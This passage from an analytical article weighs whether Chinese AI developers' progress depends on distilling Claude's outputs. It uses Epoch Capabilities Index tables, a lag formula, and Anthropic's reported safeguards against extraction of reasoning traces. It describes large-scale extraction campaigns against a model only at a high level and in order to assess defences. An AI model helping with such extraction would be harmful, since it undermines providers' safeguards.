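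Epoch calls this evidence patchy, and the comparisons measure different things. The gap between the GPQA and mathematics results suggests that no single figure applies to every skill. The preference for GPT-5 comes from votes, which partly reflect style. Epoch also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have little reason to do that if copying had replaced research.

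### What the records can prove

Records of prompts, accounts and traffic can show that a company sent millions of requests to Claude, and the content of those requests can make it very likely that the company wanted training data. These records can't show how much the company's model improved. Klein called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely.

Measuring the benefit of copied data would require two copies of the same base model, trained identically except that only one used the copied data. No such comparison is public for any of the accused companies. Even that test could exaggerate the benefit, because a company cut off from Claude would train instead on another model's answers, its own model's best attempts or solutions written by people. A fairer test would replace Claude's text with the best substitute available for the same money.

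The parties also have a stake in the answer. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress. In its February post, Anthropic argued that people wrongly take Chinese progress as evidence that limits on chip exports have failed, when that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The larger the effect of copying, the stronger this argument becomes. The Chinese companies, in contrast, have an interest in presenting their success as their own work. The sceptics have a stake too, since Lambert and Zyphra's researcher both work with synthetic data from other models.

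### Independent tests of the accused developers' models

If the students had copied only style, they should do badly on tests with definite answers. They don't. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

| Model | Release | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 145.6 | 142–152 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143–152 |
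| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145–155 |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | April 2026 | 149.9 | 148–157 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148–159 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 153.5 | 151–161 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 158.2 | 155–166 |

GPT-4 scored about 126 on this index in March 2023, so all these models score far above the teachers of that year. The table also contains little evidence that more copying produces a better model. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same as Kimi K2 Thinking, released a month earlier, although Anthropic later attributed over 20 times as many exchanges to Moonshot as to DeepSeek. But the companies may have used some of those exchanges to train later models, and both may have used other teachers.

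High scores could still come from training aimed at well-known benchmarks. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* checked for this by comparing results on AIME 2024 with those on the newer AIME 2025. GAIR, a research group, measured a fall of 19.4% for Chinese models and 15.6% for Western ones. Vals, an evaluation company, measured falls of 11.2% and 10.8%. The writer dismisses both comparisons because they included many weak models, and prefers one that showed a wider difference. Even so, the Chinese models kept most of their performance on the newer test, which they could hardly have done by memorising answers.

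Some evidence also comes from outside ordinary benchmarks. According to Anthropic, as reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, a US centre judged Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. Anthropic says that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from American models to develop it. The assessment is evidence that the model is capable, but testing a finished model can't confirm where its capabilities came from.

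### What a short lag can and cannot show

Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models as a group have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

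Copying would produce a lag of several months. A company can't collect a new model's answers until the model is available, and then it needs time to filter them, train on them and release the result. But a company that copies nothing could trail by the same amount. Methods spread through papers and people changing jobs, and the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls over time, so a developer with fewer chips reaches that level later.

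A simple formula shows how these explanations can lead to the same lag. Let $R$ be the leader's computing power divided by the follower's, and let $g$ be the factor by which the computation needed for a given score falls each year. If both companies otherwise work equally well, the follower's lag in years is

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

In an invented example, the computation needed falls tenfold a year. A developer with a third of the leader's computing power and no copied data is $\ln 3 / \ln 10$ years behind, or about six months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be a year behind without copying, but about six months behind if copying makes its computing power go 3.3 times as far. Someone who sees only the lag can't tell the two developers apart without good estimates of $R$ and $g$, and both are uncertain.

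Changes in the lag are not much more informative. SCSP estimates that the gap between the best US and Chinese models fell from about 26 ECI points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then widened to 9 by November 2025. The gap was smallest before the campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026, though the US agencies date the first campaigns to late 2024. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. SCSP acknowledges Chinese engineering gains but says benchmark data alone can't separate them from gains due to distillation.

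Benchmarks may also make the lag look shorter than it is. Lambert thinks Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes their models seem somewhat closer to the frontier than they are, and Epoch warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular tests. Such practices make copying harder to measure, because they can narrow the gap in scores without any change in underlying capability.

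### Limits on access to reasoning traces

A better test may now be under way. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract from Claude by 90 to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic focused on reasoning traces because it considers them the most valuable data for training a student model.

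KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic's figures have not been independently audited and cover only Anthropic's platform, so the companies may have turned to other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold up against new techniques.

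If the cut is real, it creates a partial natural experiment. Models that the accused companies train from now on should contain much less of Claude's reasoning. If the companies' development depends mainly on distillation, those models should fall further behind the frontier, probably first in coding and tool use, which the campaigns targeted most. If Claude's traces were mainly a convenience, the lag should change little.

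Several things will make the result hard to interpret. The companies can keep using traces they have already collected, so any effect may take more than one generation of models to appear. They can distill other models, or train on Claude's final answers, which these figures don't count. The US agencies have advised American companies to alter their responses to suspected distillers, which could make the remaining data less useful. The US government also announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, and a chip shortage would slow the same companies at the same time. The ECI is imprecise for this purpose, since its confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 spans 11 points, more than the average gap between open and closed models.

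Comparing companies and skills would show more clearly than the average lag whether a chip shortage or the loss of Claude's traces is holding developers back. A chip shortage should affect a developer's work in general, including skills for which it never relied on Claude. Losing the traces should hurt heavy users such as Alibaba most, and should hurt coding with tools more than competition mathematics, where developers have many other models to learn from.
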